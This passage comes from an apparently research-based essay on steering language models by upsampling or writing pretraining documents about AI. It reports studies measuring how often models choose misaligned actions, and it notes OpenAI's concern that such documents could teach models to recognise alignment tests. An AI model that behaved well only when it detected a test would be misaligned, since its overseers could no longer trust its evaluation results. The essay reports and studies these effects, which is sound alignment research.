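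A developer who needs a fixed amount of extra text should get better results from repeating many passages a few times than from repeating a few passages many times. Chai and Xiong found a small advantage for showing a larger set twice over showing a smaller set four times. Sedova and colleagues found a larger advantage when they loosened a quality filter. After 30 billion training tokens, models trained with the top 10% of documents had a loss of 2.33 on the target text, compared with 2.80 for models that had to repeat the top 1%. A looser filter for passages about friendly robots would similarly need fewer repeats, but it would also let in more ambiguous portrayals.

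Small trials can misjudge the best mixture if they change the repetition rate. A trial with one-sixteenth of the training tokens shows each AI passage one-sixteenth as often, unless the developer also shrinks the set of passages. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) shrank the set in a trial for a model with 1.17 billion parameters. Their estimate of the best mixture was off by 0.10 with this correction and by 0.85 without it.

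All of these experiments measured how well models predict text. They don't show how many times a model would have to read about a robot saving a dock worker before it behaved differently as an assistant.

### Adding documents written about AI

Tice and colleagues measured how models say they would behave. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One received ordinary text, and another received text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two received ordinary text plus newly written documents, which made up about 1% of their tokens and showed AIs misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other.

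The models then answered 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers an AI two actions, one of them misaligned. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and similar sources about AI safety, and generated the added documents from the same scenarios. They based the other 1,503 on textbook material and wrote no matching documents for them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. The post-training figures are for tests without a system prompt, the standing instruction that tells a model what role to play.

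| Training text | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Added misalignment documents | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Added alignment documents | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The alignment documents had by far the largest effect, and most of it remained after post-training. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained with alignment documents.

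The effect of the misalignment documents is harder to interpret. Random guessing would select the misaligned action half the time, so 51% could reflect confusion rather than a preference for misbehaving. On the textbook questions, these documents made no difference before post-training, and after post-training, the model trained on them did better than the unfiltered one. Documents added later in training had a clearer effect. Models trained on them only in midtraining chose the misaligned action on 67% of the article questions, and models trained on them after midtraining did so on 74%. After post-training, both still chose it about 45% of the time.

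Filtering contributed little once the alignment documents were present. Before post-training, adding them to filtered text reduced misaligned choices on the article questions to 4%, compared with 9% when they were added to unfiltered text. After post-training, the filtered version did slightly worse, at 16% compared with 13%.

These results don't show what would happen if a developer repeated the novel. The added documents averaged about 740 tokens and were about AI throughout, so each could fit in one training sequence without any text about fishing. They were also new, whereas upsampling usually means repeating documents already in the corpus, many of which are mostly about other subjects.

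The drop from 45% to 31% with filtering has a similar limitation, because the filter also removed the text around the AI passages. To isolate the effect of the passages, researchers could keep the flagged documents but mask the loss on the parts about AI. They would also need repeated runs, because each model in the table comes from a single run.

### Long stories with a friendly AI

Tice and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the case of the novel. They had 5,219 public-domain works of fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to add a kind and dependable AI companion. The stories averaged about 169,000 tokens and together made up nearly 2% of the midtraining text. A second set of 28,872 stories, averaging about 12,000 tokens, featured a virtuous being of an invented kind.

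Both sets reduced misaligned choices much less than the short documents did, even though the rewritten classics contained more tokens in total. The researchers suggest dilution as one explanation, since most of a story goes to plot, scenery and other characters. But the short documents also described the same kinds of high-stakes decision as the test questions, whereas a story about an AI companion on a raft does not involve a choice about deceiving its developers. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the low share of text about AI. A fairer test would compare short scenes from the stories with the complete books, using the same number of tokens about AI.

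### How far the effect reaches

OpenAI tested the documents on a more capable model. Its researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs (roughly 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about misaligned AIs. A third copy got no extra documents. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

The three copies ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues, but their scores were closer together. On most of the chat tests for deception and other misbehaviour, the two copies with extra documents scored about the same as each other, and on all of them they scored at least as well as the third copy. Average scores did not differ significantly on tests in which the model acted as an agent.

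OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may help by making the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. The table above shows an odd result for misalignment documents after post-training, which fits that idea. If OpenAI is right, finding passages about AI would matter more than labelling their portrayals correctly, at least for behaviour far from the scenarios in the documents. However, OpenAI tried only one collection of fictional scenarios and notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

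In a later study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented world instead of stories about AI in general. In this world, AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. In one version the clerks follow a charter that favours qualified crews with the fewest recent jobs, and in another they choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice.

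When the policies later conflicted, the model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. Replacing just 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. A developer who repeats passages about friendly robots could likewise end up with a model that describes friendly robots well but doesn't act like one.

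Baines and colleagues also found that documents about the charter helped less when they described its rules without showing a clerk applying them. If this carries over to ordinary text, a scene in which a robot decides to save someone may be worth repeating more often than a paragraph that calls robots trustworthy.

Findings also differ on when to add the text. Tice and colleagues found that adding 500 million tokens of alignment documents after midtraining worked almost as well as spreading about ten times as many over the whole of training. After post-training, the models made misaligned choices 15% and 13% of the time, respectively. Minder and colleagues found that comments added only at the end made models harder to trick into harmful answers, but only comments present from the start improved their choices in moral dilemmas about AI. The studies used different texts and tests, so neither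 result settles when to repeat a passage from a novel.

### Writing new text or extracting old passages

Whether a corpus has enough AI text to repeat depends on which portrayals a developer wants. Suppose 0.5% of a 500-billion-token corpus, or 2.5 billion tokens, is about AI. To add another 5 billion tokens, the developer would show each passage three times in total, well within the limits above. But if only a tenth of that text portrays AI favourably, and the developer repeats only that tenth, adding 5 billion tokens would mean showing each favourable passage 21 times, slightly more than the most that Sedova and colleagues found useful.

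Newly written text avoids that shortage. A writer or language model can introduce the AI at the start, make the portrayal clear and fit the whole document into one training sequence, so nobody has to find where a scene begins and ends or guess what "it" refers to. The strongest evidence that added text can change a model's choices also comes from newly written documents.

One objection to writing new text is that it can be more repetitive than it looks. Tice and colleagues used six language models to write an average of about 2,800 alignment documents for each article question. The documents for a given question varied in wording but shared the same situation and right answer. This may be why the effect was strong on similar questions and faded in OpenAI's tests. Natural passages come from many authors and show AI in situations that nobody designing a test would think of, such as a forum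 member asking a chatbot about an outboard motor.

Models trained with new alignment documents added scored two to four points lower on average on general ability tests, although differences between single runs could explain some of that. OpenAI says such documents might also teach models to recognise alignment tests, in which case better scores on those tests would not mean better behaviour. Repeating natural passages about AI safety could have the same effect.

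A developer can also combine the two approaches by basing a new passage on an old one. A language model could rewrite the robot scene as a complete two-page story that introduces the robot, shows the attack and reveals who had the remote control. It could then write versions with different characters and settings instead of repeating the same words. But to include the twist, it would need a summary of the rest of the novel, so a person or a model would still have to read the whole book.
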